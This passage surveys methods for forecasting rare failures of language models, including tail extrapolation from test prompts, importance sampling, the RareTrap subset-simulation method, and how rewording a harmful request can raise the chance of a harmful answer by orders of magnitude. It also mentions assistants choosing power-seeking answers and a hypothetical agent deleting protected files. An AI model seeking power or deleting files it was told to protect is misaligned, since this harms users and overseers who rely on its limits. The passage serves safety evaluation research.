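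Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of test prompts to a much larger number in deployment. They estimate v(x) for every test prompt and fit a curve to the ten highest values. If Q(n) is the chance of failure that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, the curve is

−log Q(n) = C n^(−k),

where C and k are fitted constants. Extreme value theory, which also justified the fitted tails for exposure data, suggests this shape under fairly general conditions.

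In an invented example with 1,000 test prompts, one in 100 has a failure chance of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least one in 10,000. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, the exponent of ten goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. Applying the same factor to each further tenfold increase in n gives a forecast failure chance of about 0.2 percent for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 percent for the riskiest of 100,000.

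Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

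Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for v(x), because calculating it takes little compute. Angell and colleagues replaced this probability with importance sampling estimates. They could use 30 percent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to reliably predict the worst cases among the rest.

Both studies assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. If users start giving an agent a new type of task that is absent from the test set and triggers a different fault, a curve fitted to ten high values won't account for that fault.

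### What could count as a region

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how often rare outputs occur from exploring their structure, much as vehicle testers separate scoring sampled scenarios from mapping failure regions. The approaches below for text fall well short of mapping a region with a boundary and a measurable volume.

The closest method is RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It creates a numeric space and turns each point into a prompt. Each point consists of 200 numbers drawn from a bell curve. A fixed rule converts them into 40 positions in the space where a small language model represents its tokens, and the token nearest each position goes into the prompt. All the points that produce the same sequence of tokens form a flat-sided cell, and the probability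 of drawing a point in that cell is the probability of the sequence.

A failure region is then a collection of cells, and subset simulation can estimate its total probability. Eshra and colleagues looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that were almost entirely repetition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, had an estimated 0.03 percent chance of producing an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 runs, and plain sampling would have produced about one such answer in that many runs.

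This region has a size, but the size depends on which small model the testers use to build the prompts:

| Model under test and failure | Prompts built with Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts built with Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, very long answer | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, repetition | 5.7% | 0.61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, very long answer | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, repetition | 5.0% | 0.09% |

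For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of repetition differs 56-fold between the two columns. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a common measure for comparing models, and warn that they are not estimates of how often the failures occur in real use. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and none of the 200 coordinates represents anything an engineer would recognise. RareTrap collects failing prompts from inside the failure region but does not trace its boundary.

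Testers could instead group failing prompts by meaning, but prompts with the same meaning can have very different chances of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. The rewordings often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the riskiest rewording.

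That comparison uses the worst of 25 rewordings, and the smaller number is far too low to check with 10,000 plain samples. Still, a cluster of prompts with the same meaning can evidently contain both safe and dangerous wordings. Testers could report the cluster's average chance of failure if they specified how often users choose each wording. But the cluster's edge would mark where the meaning changes, which may have little to do with where the model starts to fail.

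Families of tasks are another candidate for a parameter space. Jones and colleagues varied an assistant's setup instructions by field, such as sales or medicine, and by personality. They then forecast how likely the worst instructions were to make the assistant choose, for example, a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. Fields and personalities have no natural order, so there is no boundary to locate between those that lead to failures and those that don't.

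Varying a measurable factor would put the tests in order, as corridor width did for the driving agents. Suppose testers ask an agent to free up disk space and vary the number of protected files in the folder from 1 to 1,000. They could run each version 50 times and find how many protected files there are when the agent deletes one in half of the runs. That boundary has a unit and a margin of error, but it is a single point on a line and encloses no volume. It also holds only for that task in that wording, so the testers would have to reword the task several times and measure how far the boundary moves. To estimate a failure probability, they would also need usage records showing how often people give the agent such a task and how many protected files are involved.
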